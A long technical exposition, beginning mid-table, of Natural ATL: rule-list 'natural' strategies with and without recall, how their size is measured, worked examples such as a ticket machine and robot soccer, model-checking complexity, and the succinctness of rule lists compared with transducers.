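| 8 | 6.8 seconds | 3,852 seconds |
| 10 | no answer within two hours | 4,264 seconds |

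A third method, which Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone published in 2023, merges states that look alike into abstract states. It took less than two and a half minutes in all three cases.

On the rover formulas, the sub-model procedure took about a second, while bounded recall timed out with a window of 2. On a larger version of the rover model with 300 states, the sub-model procedure took about ten minutes. Puzzlingly, the formula about taking a picture and returning is listed as true under bounded recall with a window of 1, although Catta and colleagues say it is false without memory.

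### Which answers carry over

The table assumes that the formula has a single ability operator with no negation in front of it. It also assumes that every coalition member recognises the starting state, so it does not matter whether a strategy must succeed only from that state or also from states that look like it.

| Method | Does "yes" answer the original question? | Does "no"? | When is there no answer? |
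|---|---|---|---|
| k internal states | yes | no | never |
| ranked agents | yes | yes | if the model has no suitable ranking |
| pooled observations | no | yes | never |
| window with "undefined" | yes | yes | if neither side has a strategy with that window |
| sub-models | yes | yes, if the sub-model contains the starting state | for just over 20% of the test models |

A verifier can combine the first and third methods. A "yes" for some k or a "no" with pooled observations settles the original question. But the answer can also be "no" for every k and "yes" with pooling, as with Alice and Bob's errands, where the answer to the original question is "no".

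Vester's signalling game gives the same results if its Turing machine never repeats a configuration. But in that case the players can win with perfect recall even without pooling, so the answer to the original question is "yes".

Bounded recall and sub-models cannot settle this game either. A "yes" from either method would mean the players could win with finite memory, and a correct method cannot return "no".

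## What is a natural strategy, and how is NatATL checked without recall?

A memoryless strategy, which has only one internal state, can still be complex. It assigns an action to every state of the model, so in a model with a million states it may be a table of a million unrelated entries. In ATL, an agent has the ability to enforce a goal even if the only strategy that achieves it is such a table.

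Jamroga and colleagues object that nobody could follow such a strategy, let alone think of it. Their main example is a ticket machine at a railway station. The ATL formula ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩F ticket means that the customer can guarantee getting a ticket. It is true even if the simplest way to get one takes millions of rules with complicated conditions, in which case the machine would meet its specification and still be useless. The same objection applies to simple robots and sensors with little memory.

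*Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2017) introduced Natural ATL (NatATL), in which only strategies with a short description count.

### Rules and their size

A *natural memoryless strategy* is an ordered list of rules (φ₁, α₁), …, (φₙ, αₙ). Each condition φᵢ is a Boolean formula over the atomic propositions, each αᵢ is an action, and the last condition is always ⊤. In every state, the agent follows the first rule whose condition is true there, and the model must allow that rule's action in that state. (For agents with recall, the conditions are regular expressions instead.)

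In the building with the hall h, rooms a and b and waiting room w, the robot can always go left with the list

(h, left), (⊤, wait).

A single rule would not be enough, because no action is available to the robot in all four states.

The size of a condition is its number of symbols, not counting parentheses, so ¬a ∧ b has size 4 and ⊤ has size 1. Jamroga and colleagues consider three measures for a whole strategy:

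- the number of different propositions in its conditions;
- the size of its largest condition;
- the total size of all its conditions.

They use the total size. For a coalition, they add up the sizes of the members' strategies.

Under this measure, a strategy with several short rules is smaller than one with a single long condition. The porter can release every door with (a ∨ b, release), (⊤, wait), which has size 4, or with (a, release), (b, release), (⊤, wait), which has size 3 because two separate rules replace the "or". The order of the rules can also replace "not", since a rule applies only where all earlier conditions are false.

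Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone (2020), in *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols*, interpret total size as the mental effort needed to devise, memorise and carry out a strategy. They use it to grade the security of voting systems, because voters tend to skip checks that take too much effort. However, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* that the measure covers only conditions and ignores the resources that actions use.

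### Abilities with a bound

NatATL has the same grammar as ATL, except that ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k, where the bound k is a natural number, replaces ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

An ability formula is true in a state if the coalition A has a natural strategy of total size at most k whose outcomes from that state all satisfy the goal. The bound does not apply to the opponents, so a customer's five-symbol plan must get the ticket even if no short list of rules could describe the machine's behavior.

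The bound makes it possible to state how hard something is. Jamroga and colleagues suggest defining the level of a computer game as the k for which

⟨⟨player⟩⟩≤k F win ∧ ¬⟨⟨player⟩⟩≤k−1 F win

is true, which is the size of the smallest winning strategy. For a voting system, it might be enough that a voter and a vote-buyer have no joint strategy of size 50 or less that guarantees payment for the right vote. If selling a vote takes a longer plan than that, most voters could not follow it and would not trust the buyer to do so either.

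Raising k never makes a true ability formula false, but adding members to the coalition can. The robot alone can reach a with a strategy of size 2. The robot and porter together have no strategy of size 2 at all for this building, because the porter needs rules too, even if its actions don't affect the goal. In ATL, by contrast, a larger coalition can always do at least as much as a smaller one.

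NatATL still includes CTL. The empty coalition has only the empty strategy, which has size 0, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩≤0 means "on all paths".

### Thirteen symbols or five

The ticket machine's model has eleven states and two agents, the customer and the machine's program. The program can run in a helpful mode or a default mode. Its implementation is flawed, so the customer can sometimes pay or cancel at the wrong moment and may end up in an error state.

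| Label | States | What the customer should do |
|---|---|---|
| none | q₀ to q₃ | select |
| selected | q₄ to q₆ | pay |
| paid | q₇, q₈ | idle |
| ticket | q₉ | idle |
| error | q₁₀ | idle |

An ordinary memoryless strategy for this model is a table with eleven entries. The one that Jamroga and colleagues give as an example makes the customer cancel in q₂ for no good reason, which is easy to miss in such a table. Their first natural strategy is clearer:

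1. (¬ticket ∧ ¬selected ∧ ¬paid ∧ ¬error, select)
2. (selected, pay)
3. (⊤, idle)

The first condition has four propositions, four negations and three conjunctions, which makes 11 symbols. The other two conditions have one symbol each, so the total size is 13. The following list prescribes the same action in every state but has size 5:

1. (paid, idle)
2. (ticket, idle)
3. (error, idle)
4. (selected, pay)
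5. (⊤, select)

No successful list is shorter. The customer starts in q₀, which has no label, and can only select or do nothing there. If the strategy prescribes doing nothing, the machine stays in q₀ forever, so some rule must prescribe "select" in q₀. That rule must not apply in a state labelled selected, paid, ticket or error, because "select" is unavailable in all of them. A formula that does not mention a proposition has the same truth value in a state with only that label as in a state with none. Each of the four propositions must therefore occur in this rule's condition or in an earlier one. With the final ⊤, that makes at least five symbols.

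In q₀, then, ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩≤5 F ticket is true and ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩≤4 F ticket is false. (Jamroga and colleagues also cite the first list as proof that a bound of 9 is enough. That is true, but only the second list shows it.)

The minimum size depends on the exact definition of a rule list. If the customer could skip rules whose action is unavailable, three rules with the condition ⊤ would be enough: select if possible, otherwise pay if possible, otherwise idle. That list would have size 3, but the definition does not allow it.

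### Is the choice of representation arbitrary?

With a different notation or a different measure, the same strategy would have a different size, and k = 10 would admit different strategies. Jamroga and colleagues accept that the most natural representation is partly a matter of opinion. They defend theirs with four reasons:

- A model may have a huge number of states but usually has few propositions. The modeller picks these to capture what matters, often to match what the agents perceive, so agents are likely to think in the same terms.
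- Condition-action rules have a long history in expert systems, automated planning, agent programming and robotics.
- People can only use plans of manageable complexity, as research on bounded rationality and usability also assumes.
- Experiments on concept learning suggest that people find a concept harder the longer the formula that defines it.

The first three are reasons to use rules and limit their size, but they don't favour counting symbols over other measures. Only the last concerns the measure.

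The case for measuring complexity by formula length rests mainly on an experiment by Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). Participants learned to recognise species of "amoeba" that differed in three or four two-valued features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. For each species, they saw all the examples and non-examples on one screen, then classified the same amoebas one by one. Feldman tested 41 logical types of concept and found that people made more mistakes on concepts whose shortest formula was longer. He counted only occurrences of propositions, whereas NatATL also counts "not", "and" and "or". Formula length and whether the examples or the non-examples were the smaller group together explained about half of the variance.

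Later work weakened the result. Feldman had used approximate methods to shorten his formulas, and Vigo, in *A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts* (2006), found shorter ones. Feldman's lengths had exactly matched the order of difficulty of six classic concepts, but the corrected lengths do not. Two of the six now have the same length, although people consistently find one of them easier.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013), attribute almost 20% of the variance to the second factor alone. They also describe an experiment in which participants had to work out how three switches controlled a light. Only 2% of the descriptions were the shortest possible formulas, and many used ideas that Boolean formulas don't express directly, such as two switches being in the same position. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist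 models* (2026) re-examined data on 108 concepts and suggested that inference over logical rules may not fully explain how people learn them.

Learning to recognise a category also differs from following a plan. Studies of people reading finished rules are closer to the ticket machine case, and they point to other sources of difficulty. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), extra lines and newly introduced concepts slowed people down much more than repeated variables did. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites a comparison in which people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than if-then-else lists. Natural strategies are if-then-else lists, because each rule applies only if no earlier one does.

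NatATL's measure counts the size of each line's condition but adds nothing for the line itself or for its dependence on earlier rules. The ticket strategy of size 5 has five lines and relies on their order, while the one of size 13 has only three lines. Customers might well find the strategy of size 13 easier. The evidence supports the general idea that complicated conditions are hard for people, but it doesn't show that a strategy of size 5 is easier than one of size 13, or which size bound k suits a real customer.

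### What rules cannot distinguish

The conditions in a natural strategy can only refer to atomic propositions. Two states with the same label therefore always get the same action, even in a model where every agent sees the exact state.

Jamroga and colleagues show the effect of this with a bank robber, in a model adapted from Schobbens. In the starting state, the robber gets into the bank while the other agent sets a code to 0 or 1. Code 0 leads to state q₁ and code 1 to q₂. Both states are labelled "inside", and their labels don't reveal the code. The right code gives the robber access, and the wrong one sets off the alarm.

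In q₁, the robber can win with the rule (inside, try 0) and some default for the other states. In q₂, the rule (inside, try 1) works. For a small k, the formula

⟨⟨robber⟩⟩≤k X ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩≤k F access

is therefore true in the starting state, because the robber has a short winning strategy wherever the first step leads. But ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩≤k F access is false there for every k. Its strategy has to work for both codes, and any natural strategy tries the same code in q₁ and q₂. An ordinary memoryless strategy can simply assign different actions to the two states, so in ATL both formulas are true.

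The robber's problem resembles that of the robot in the dark corridor, but the cause is different. The robot could not see which corridor state it was in, while the robber's rules lack a proposition to express the difference between states. The modeller could add one for the code.

The example also breaks a law that ATL's backward search depends on. In ATL, a coalition can enforce F p exactly if p is already true or the coalition can move to a state from which it can enforce F p:

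⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p ↔ p ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p

In NatATL, only the left-to-right direction is valid. If p is not already true, a strategy that eventually reaches p also works for both operators on the right-hand side. The other direction fails because strategies that work from different successor states may not combine into a single strategy. The laws for until and weak until fail in the same direction. Jamroga and colleagues prove that this remains so even if the bound on the left can be any function of the two bounds on the right.

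More labels would help the robber, but the law would still fail. Suppose there are 1,000 codes and the labels reveal which one is set. Once inside, the robber still needs only one rule for the code, but a strategy from the starting state needs at least 1,000 rules because there are 1,000 different actions. No bound that depends only on the size of the short strategies could hold for every number of codes.

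### Trying every rule list

Since the backward search no longer works, the algorithm looks for a whole strategy, as it does under partial observation. For a formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k γ with no ability formulas inside the goal γ, it tries every natural strategy for A with total size at most k. Each time, it deletes the transitions that the strategy's rules disallow and runs a CTL model checker on the rest. The formula is true in a state if, for at least one of these strategies, γ holds on all remaining paths from that state. Different states may need different strategies, as q₁ and q₂ do for the robber.

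The algorithm checks nested formulas from the inside out, as for ATL, but strategies for outer formulas must not use the labels it adds for inner ones. Otherwise, agents could base their choices on propositions that the original model doesn't contain.

To estimate the number of candidates, let |Prop| be the number of propositions, |Bool| the number of Boolean symbols and |Act| the number of actions.

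- A condition of size at most k is a string of at most k symbols, so there are on the order of (|Prop| + |Bool|)^k conditions.
- Combining each condition with an action gives (|Prop| + |Bool|)^k · |Act| possible rules.
- Every condition has at least one symbol, so a strategy of size at most k has at most k rules. Raising the number of rules to the power k gives

(|Prop| + |Bool|)^(k²) · |Act|^k.

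Checking one candidate takes time proportional to m · |γ|, where m is the number of transitions and |γ| is the length of the goal. If k is fixed, the exponents k² and k are constants, and the total time is polynomial in the size of the model and the formula. NatATL model checking with memoryless strategies is then in P.

This count is higher than necessary because it allows each of the k conditions to have k symbols, while the definition limits their total length to k. A tighter count treats the whole list as one string of at most k symbols, where a new rule may or may not begin after each symbol. For a single agent, this gives at most about (2 · (|Prop| + |Bool|) · |Act|)^k candidates, with k instead of k² in the exponent.

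The difference is large even for the ticket machine. With four propositions, the four symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and ⊤, and the customer's four actions, the first formula gives about 4 × 10²⁵ candidates for k = 5. The tighter count gives fewer than 550 million, most of which aren't well-formed. Both counts grow exponentially with k. Existing tools generate the candidates explicitly, which takes much more computation than checking a single strategy. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) identifies this search as the main practical bottleneck.

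When the bound k and the formula are both fixed, the problem is easier than ATL model checking, which is P-hard even for a fixed formula. A natural strategy then consists of a constant number of symbols and actions, so an algorithm can write down each candidate in turn using only logarithmic memory. The remaining step is CTL model checking for a fixed formula, which can be done in nondeterministic logarithmic space.

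Besides rule lists, the argument works for any notation that has polynomially many strategies of a fixed size, as long as an algorithm can quickly look up the action for each state. Decision trees, which Jamroga and colleagues suggest as a possible extension, also meet these conditions.

### When the bound is part of the input

If k can vary, trying every rule list takes exponential time. For a formula with a single ability operator, an algorithm can guess one list instead and check it in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

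To show that it is also NP-hard, Jamroga and colleagues adapt the game that Jamroga and Dix used for partial observation, in which a refuter picks a clause and a verifier picks one of its variables and declares it true or false. Take the Boolean formula

(x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃).

The refuter's choice leads to a state labelled C₁ or C₂, and the verifier's choice leads to a state labelled with the variable's name. A declaration that makes the clause true leads to a state labelled win.

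The verifier can now tell the two states labelled x₃ apart, but a natural strategy still prescribes the same declaration in both because they share a label. So the verifier can again win exactly if the Boolean formula is satisfiable. Here is a winning strategy:

1. (C₁, pick x₁)
2. (C₂, pick x₂)
3. (x₁, true)
4. (x₂, true)
5. (x₃, true)
6. (⊤, wait)

This strategy has size 6, and no winning strategy is smaller. Waiting is the verifier's only option in the unlabelled starting state, but it cannot wait in a state with any of the five other labels mentioned here. By the same argument as for the ticket machine, the strategy must mention all five. For n clauses and m variables, the right bound is therefore n + m + 1. Jamroga and colleagues use n + m, which doesn't count the final rule and would make the ability formula false in this example. With the corrected bound, model checking is still NP-complete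 for one ability operator.

In this reduction, for any bound k of at least 6, whether the verifier can win depends only on whether the Boolean formula is satisfiable. The difficulty comes from states that share a label, much as it does from states that look alike under partial observation.

These results measure k by its value, and Jamroga and colleagues leave open what happens if k is written in binary. Binary encoding makes no difference for memoryless strategies. A model with n states has at most n different labels, and if it has p propositions, a formula with fewer than 3p symbols can pick out any one of them. Each coalition member therefore needs at most 3pn + 1 symbols to express any natural strategy. An algorithm can replace a larger k with this number times the number of members, so the strategies it guesses stay polynomial in size.

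For formulas with nested abilities, the problem is Δ₂P-complete, as it is for uniform memoryless strategies under partial observation. Jamroga and colleagues adapt the proof by Jamroga and Dix, with its list of Boolean formulas that may depend on earlier ones, and build the games for earlier formulas into the games for later ones. If a clause requires an earlier formula to be unsatisfiable, the verifier can move to a state labelled neg, and the ability formula for the game then requires that the verifier cannot win the earlier game from there:

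Ψᵢ = ⟨⟨v⟩⟩≤k (¬neg U (win ∨ (neg ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩≤0 X ¬Ψᵢ₋₁))).

The published proof again sets k to n + m. This is too small when one game contains others, because a single strategy may need rules for all of them. A bound that allows one rule per label is large enough and still polynomial in the input size.

If every state has a different label and k is at least 3pn + 1 for each member of the coalition, natural strategies can express every memoryless strategy, so ATL's backward search gives the right answer.

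## What can natural strategies with recall do that memoryless ones cannot?

To visit both rooms of the building, the robot can turn left in the hall until it has been in room a, and right from then on. No memoryless rule list expresses this plan, because its conditions describe only the present state. Jamroga and colleagues therefore let agents with recall use regular expressions as conditions, which they consider more intuitive for people than the states of an automaton. The robot's plan becomes

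1. (`⊤*·a·⊤*·h`, right)
2. (`⊤*·h`, left)
3. (`⊤*`, wait)

The first condition matches every history that passes through a and ends in the hall.

### Conditions on the history

A *natural strategy with recall* is an ordered list of rules (r₁, α₁), …, (rₙ, αₙ). Each rᵢ is a regular expression whose letters are Boolean formulas over the atomic propositions. A history matches r if r generates a sequence of formulas, of the same length as the history, in which each formula is true in the state at its position. For example, h a w h matches `⊤*·a·⊤*·h` because the expression generates the sequence ⊤, a, ⊤, h. The agent follows the first rule that the history matches, and that rule's action must be available in the history's last state. The last rule is always (`⊤*`, idle), which every history matches.

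An expression can describe the whole history or only its end. In one example, a Wild West explorer has the rule (`safe*`, dig for gold), which applies only while every state so far has been safe. A history such as (safe, unsafe, safe) doesn't match, so the explorer never digs again, even after the danger has passed. The rule (`⊤*·¬safe·¬safe`, hide) depends only on the last two states, which must both be unsafe.

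Conditions of this second kind start with `⊤*`, meaning "any history". The size of a condition is its number of symbols, as for memoryless strategies, but without this prefix. So `⊤*·¬safe·¬safe` has size 5 instead of 8. `⊤*` on its own has size 1. The robot's three rules have sizes 6, 1 and 1, so its strategy has size 8.

### The attacker and the goalkeeper

The main example is a small model of robot soccer. An attacker runs towards the goal with the ball, and the goalkeeper either moves out or stays on the line. One step later, the attacker can lob the ball over the goalkeeper or shoot straight.

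| State | Label | Attacker's options | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | none | run | q₁ if the goalkeeper moves out, q₂ if it stays |
| q₁ | moved | run | q₃ |
| q₂ | stayed | run | q₄ |
| q₃ | none | lob or shoot | q₅ after a lob, q₆ after a shot |
| q₄ | none | lob or shoot | q₆ after a lob, q₅ after a shot |
| q₅ | goal | idle | q₅ |
| q₆ | none | idle | q₆ |

Jamroga and colleagues give the attacker this strategy:

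1. (`⊤`, run)
2. (`⊤·⊤`, run)
3. (`⊤*·moved·⊤`, lob)
4. (`⊤*·stayed·⊤`, shoot)
5. (`⊤*`, idle)

Rules 1 and 2 depend only on the number of steps taken, since they match all histories of length one and two. Rules 3 and 4 depend on what happened one step earlier.

| History | First matching rule | Action |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | 1 | run |
| q₀ q₁ | 2 | run |
| q₀ q₁ q₃ | 3 | lob |
| q₀ q₂ q₄ | 4 | shoot |
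| q₀ q₁ q₃ q₅ | 5 | idle |

The attacker therefore scores whatever the goalkeeper does. The sizes are 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11, so ⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩≤11 F goal is true in q₀. A bound of 10 is also enough, because the rules (`⊤*·moved`, run) and (`⊤*·stayed`, run) can replace rule 2 and have size 1 each. (Both versions assume that histories start in q₀. The history consisting only of q₅ also matches rule 1, but the attacker cannot run there.)

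### Anything a memoryless list can do

An agent should never lose an ability by gaining recall. Putting `⊤*·` in front of every condition turns a memoryless natural strategy into one with recall. The condition `⊤*·θ` matches a history exactly if θ is true in its last state, so the agent acts as before. The strategy's size stays the same because the measure does not count the prefix.

This depends on how size is measured. Jamroga and colleagues first published the comparison in 2017, with a measure that counted the prefix. Under that measure, an agent that only has to idle has a memoryless strategy of size 1, (⊤, idle), but every strategy with recall has size at least 2 because it must contain (`⊤*`, idle). The claim that the same bound k is always enough was therefore false for k = 1. The 2019 measure solves this problem, but Aruta and colleagues define size as the total size of all regular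 expressions, with no exception for the prefix.

The 2019 definitions leave a smaller gap, because a memoryless list may end with any action but a list with recall must end with "idle". Suppose an agent has to keep a button pressed forever. The memoryless strategy (⊤, press) has size 1, but the only strategy of size 1 with recall is (`⊤*`, idle), which releases the button. The proof works if the last rule of a strategy with recall may also name any action, and the rest of this section assumes that it may.

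With this change, if a coalition can enforce a goal with a memoryless natural strategy of size k, it can also do so with recall and the same k. *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions* (2022) uses this inclusion to extend a complexity bound from strategies with recall to memoryless ones, for a version of Strategy Logic with natural strategies. The inclusion does not extend to goals that contain negated abilities. For example, recall can make a goal false if the goal requires that the attacker cannot score.

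### Why no memoryless list scores

The states q₃ and q₄ have no labels, so any memoryless natural strategy prescribes the same action in both. The goalkeeper can prevent a goal by staying on the line if that action is a lob, or by moving out if it is a shot. So ⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩≤k F goal is false for every k without recall, but true for k = 11 with recall.

The attacker has no legal memoryless natural strategy in this model. The starting state q₀ has no label either, and the attacker can only run there but cannot run in q₃. The result does not depend on this side effect of the labelling. If q₀ and q₆ had their own labels, the attacker would have many memoryless strategies, but the goalkeeper could still defeat each of them. The 2017 version of the model avoids the problem by making one action available in every state.

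Full observation makes memory unnecessary in ATL, so the attacker can use an ordinary memoryless strategy that assigns "lob" to q₃ and "shoot" to q₄. The ATL equivalence compares two kinds of strategy that can both tell all states apart, so it does not apply to natural strategies, which can only use labels. Recall helps the attacker because an earlier label supplies information that the present one lacks, just as the robot in the dark corridor could remember the colour of the lamp.

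Recall does not help if the earlier labels are the same too. The bank robber from the NatATL example is in one of two states labelled "inside", and only one code is right in each. Both histories consist of an unlabelled state followed by a state labelled "inside", so they match the same expressions. The robber therefore still cannot guarantee access, however large k is.

### A name for every set of states

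Giving each state its own label would let the attacker score without recall, but the two kinds of natural strategy would still differ for some bounds k. Suppose the goalkeeper, after moving out or staying, takes one of 1,000 positions, and each resulting state has its own label. The attacker must lob in the 1,000 states that follow "moved" and shoot in the 1,000 states that follow "stayed".

The strategy of size 11 works unchanged. A memoryless list needs at least 1,000 symbols, because it must mention every label in at least one of the groups. If it left out a label from each group, its conditions could not distinguish the two states with those labels, and it would prescribe the same action in both.

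Jamroga and colleagues restore the equivalence with a much stronger requirement. A model is *fully distinguishing* if for every set of states, some proposition is true in exactly those states. One proposition then covers all 1,000 states in which the attacker should lob. But few realistic models will meet this requirement, because a model with n states needs 2ⁿ propositions. Even the original soccer model would need 128.

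In fully distinguishing models, a coalition can enforce a goal with a memoryless natural strategy of size k if and only if it can do so with a natural strategy with recall of size k. The published proof constructs the memoryless strategy from one with recall, using one rule per state that copies the action the original strategy takes when the play first reaches that state. It concludes that the new strategy is no larger, because every new rule corresponds to an old one.

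That conclusion does not follow, because many new rules can correspond to a single old rule. For example, the strategy (`⊤*`, press) has size 1 even in a model with a million states, but the construction produces a rule for every state the play reaches.

The copied strategy may also fail to reach the goal. Suppose the robot starts in the hall and wants to reach room a with this strategy:

1. (`⊤`, right)
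2. (`⊤*·h`, left)
3. (`⊤*`, wait)

The agent goes right once, then left, and reaches a. A memoryless strategy that copies the agent's action from its first visit to the hall always goes right, so it never reaches a.

The theorem is still true, and the ATL equivalence gives a proof:

1. Restrict each coalition member to the actions that appear in its own rules. The strategy with recall uses no others, so the coalition can still enforce the goal.
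2. By the ATL equivalence, some ordinary memoryless strategy enforces the goal in the restricted model.
3. For each action that a member uses in this strategy, take the proposition that is true exactly where the member uses it, and write one rule. The last rule gets the condition ⊤.

A member that uses m actions now has m rules of size 1. Its original list had at least m rules, because each rule names only one action, and each had size at least 1. So the new strategy is no larger than the old one.

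### Translating between rules and transducers

A *deterministic finite-state transducer* is an automaton with outputs that can carry out a finite-memory strategy. Its internal states are the strategy's memory states. To compare transducers fairly with natural strategies, Jamroga and colleagues consider those that read only the label of the model's current state, which is the set of propositions true there.

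Four memory states are enough for the attacker:

| Memory state | Label read | Action | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | run | start |
| start | moved | run | out |
| start | stayed | run | line |
| out | any | lob | done |
| line | any | shoot | done |
| done | any | idle | done |

The two representations are equally expressive, so any strategy that has one form also has the other. To turn a rule list into a transducer:

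1. Translate each rule's expression into an NFA whose letters are formulas. Replace each transition on a formula with one transition for every label that makes the formula true.
2. Make each automaton deterministic with the subset construction.
3. Run all the resulting DFAs side by side. After each label, output the action of the first rule whose DFA accepts.

The published proof applies the subset construction before it replaces the formulas. This can leave the automaton nondeterministic, because several formulas may be true at once. In q₁, for example, both ⊤ and "moved" are true. Replacing the formulas first solves the problem.

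The translation in the other direction creates one rule for each memory state s and label X. The rule's condition is a regular expression for all label sequences that take the transducer from its initial state to s, followed by a formula that is true only for X. Its action is the one the transducer outputs when it reads X in s. Every history matches exactly one of these conditions, so the order of the rules doesn't matter.

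The rules this produces can be long. Let N be ¬moved ∧ ¬stayed ∧ ¬goal, which is true in states without a label, and let M be moved ∧ ¬stayed ∧ ¬goal. The rule that makes the attacker lob in q₃ becomes (`N*·M·N`, lob). Its condition has 26 symbols, compared with 3 for `⊤*·moved·⊤`.

Equal expressive power also means that natural strategies with recall, like finite-memory strategies, fall short of perfect recall.

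### When rules are exponentially shorter

Consider a model with one agent and two states, where p is true in only one state. In both states, the agent can idle, which keeps it there, or move to the other state. Any sequence of the two states is then a possible history, so histories are words over a two-letter alphabet.

Suppose the agent should move exactly when p was true k − 1 steps ago. This condition on the k-th letter from the end was the earlier example of why the subset construction can grow exponentially. The rule for moving uses the expression `⊤*·p` followed by k − 1 copies of `·⊤`, which has size 2k − 1. Adding the default rule (`⊤*`, idle) gives a strategy of size 2k.

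A transducer for this strategy must record which of the last k − 1 states satisfied p, so it needs at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ memory states. For k = 20, the rule list has size 40, while the smallest transducer has at least 524,288 memory states.

Jamroga and colleagues prove the exponential gap in the same two-state model, but take their expressions from a survey of regular-expression theory. Gruber and Holzer (2014) report in *From Finite Automata to Regular Expressions and Back* that, for infinitely many n, there is an expression over two letters with n letter occurrences whose smallest DFA has at least (5/4) · 2^(n/2) states. The agent's strategy is to move if the history matches such an expression and idle otherwise. We can turn a transducer for this strategy into a DFA for the expression by making two copies of each memory state, one for each action the transducer may just have output, so the transducer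 has at least half as many states as the smallest DFA.

The proof also requires the expression to be short when its operators are counted. Jamroga and colleagues assume at most 2n symbols, while the general bound in the survey is 4n − 1. The gap remains exponential with either bound.

*From regular expressions to deterministic finite automata* (Martynova and Okhotin, 2025) shows how large the gap can get for a single expression. It improves the upper bound from 2ⁿ + 1 states to roughly 2^(n/2) and proves a nearly matching lower bound. Both exponents have an additional term, which grows slightly faster than √n in the upper bound and slightly slower than √n in the lower bound. These results count ordinary letters, so "any state" takes two letters in the two-state model, one for p and one for ¬p, whereas in a natural strategy the single symbol ⊤ covers both.

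### Can transducers be exponentially shorter?

In 2017, Jamroga and colleagues claimed that natural strategies with recall were strictly more succinct than transducers. They had shown that rules could be exponentially shorter, and they believed that every transducer could be translated into rules of polynomial size. They sketched a translation with one rule for each transition, using an expression that traced the path back to the initial state. But they gave no bound on the length of that expression, which may have to describe many interlocking loops.

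The 2019 article calls the earlier claim wrong and drops the polynomial translation. It proves that rule lists and transducers are equally expressive and that some rule lists are exponentially shorter than any equivalent transducer. Jamroga and colleagues also conjecture the converse, that some transducers are exponentially shorter than any equivalent rule list. Neither representation would then be more succinct overall. The article's conclusion lists this incomparability among the results, but the relevant section only conjectures it.

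The conjecture is plausible because automata can be exponentially shorter than single regular expressions. Suppose there is a road from each of n towns to every town, including itself, and call a sequence of roads a route if each road starts where the previous one ended. A DFA can recognise routes by remembering only the last town reached, but Ehrenfeucht and Zeiger showed in the 1970s that any regular expression for them has size at least 2ⁿ⁻¹. Their alphabet has one letter per road, so it grows with n. *Succinctness of the Complement and Intersection of Regular Expressions* (Gelade and Neven, 2008) proves a similar result for a fixed alphabet of four letters, and Gruber and Holzer's survey shows that two letters are enough.

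These results do not settle the conjecture, because a rule list can express some conditions far more briefly than a single expression can. A rule applies only to histories that no earlier rule matches, so the list (r, idle), (`⊤*`, move) makes the agent move exactly when the history does not match r. Gelade and Neven prove that writing such a complement as a single expression can require a doubly exponential increase in size.

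The routes themselves show how much the order of rules can save. Suppose each state of a model stands for a road, with one label for the town where it starts and one for the town where it ends. To make an agent move exactly on valid routes, it is enough to describe the breaks. For each town i, add the rule

(`⊤*·to_i·¬from_i·⊤*`, idle),

which matches any history where a road to town i is followed by a road that starts elsewhere. Then end the list with (`⊤*`, move). Each of the n rules has size 7, so the strategy has size 7n + 1, although a single expression for the valid routes would be exponentially long.

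Proving the conjecture therefore takes a different family of transducers, one whose strategies stay long even when earlier rules can exclude histories. Jamroga and colleagues expect this to require a detailed comparison of DFAs with regular expressions that allow complement, and they leave that comparison open.

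## How is NatATL with recall checked, and how hard is it?

To check one rule list without recall, an algorithm deletes the transitions that the rules disallow and examines the remaining paths.

With recall, this method fails because a strategy may use different actions in the same state. For example, the robot that turns left in the hall until it has been in room a, and right after that, is certain to reach b from the hall. But if the algorithm deletes the right turn, no path reaches b, and if it keeps both turns, some of the remaining paths turn left forever. Either way, it wrongly concludes that the strategy fails.

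Jamroga and colleagues therefore unfold the model into a tree in which every history is a separate node. The algorithm can then cut exactly the branches that the strategy disallows. But the tree is infinite, so the algorithm needs a limit on how deep it searches.

### One automaton per rule

As in the translation from rules to transducers, one DFA for each rule can track whether the history matches that rule. A *configuration* consists of the current states of the model and all the DFAs. In each configuration, every coalition member follows its first rule whose DFA accepts. The opponents choose freely, the model moves, and all the DFAs read the new state's label. The configurations and the moves between them form the product of the model and the strategy.

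The attacker's strategy from the soccer example has five rules, and the table below follows the automata for the first four. The DFAs for rules 1 and 2 only count the states in the history, and are "past" once it is too long for them. For rules 3 and 4, the subset construction gives DFAs whose states are sets of NFA states. The NFA for rule 3 loops in 0, can go from 0 to 1 when it reads "moved", and goes from 1 to the accepting state 2 on any letter. The NFA for rule 4 does the same with "stayed". The DFA for rule 5, the default to idle, always accepts. In the table, a tick marks the first DFA that accepts.

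| History | Rule 1: `⊤` | Rule 2: `⊤·⊤` | Rule 3: `⊤*·moved·⊤` | Rule 4: `⊤*·stayed·⊤` | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | 1 ✓ | 1 | {0} | {0} | run |
| q₀ q₁ | past | 2 ✓ | {0, 1} | {0} | run |
| q₀ q₁ q₃ | past | past | {0, 2} ✓ | {0} | lob |
| q₀ q₁ q₃ q₅ | past | past | {0} | {0} | idle |
| q₀ q₂ | past | 2 ✓ | {0} | {0, 1} | run |
| q₀ q₂ q₄ | past | past | {0} | {0, 2} ✓ | shoot |
| q₀ q₂ q₄ q₅ | past | past | {0} | {0} | idle |

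Both histories that end in q₅, the state labelled "goal", lead to the same configuration, where the play then stays. The reachable part of the product therefore has only six configurations. Every path through it leads to q₅, so the attacker always scores.

### How long can a losing path be?

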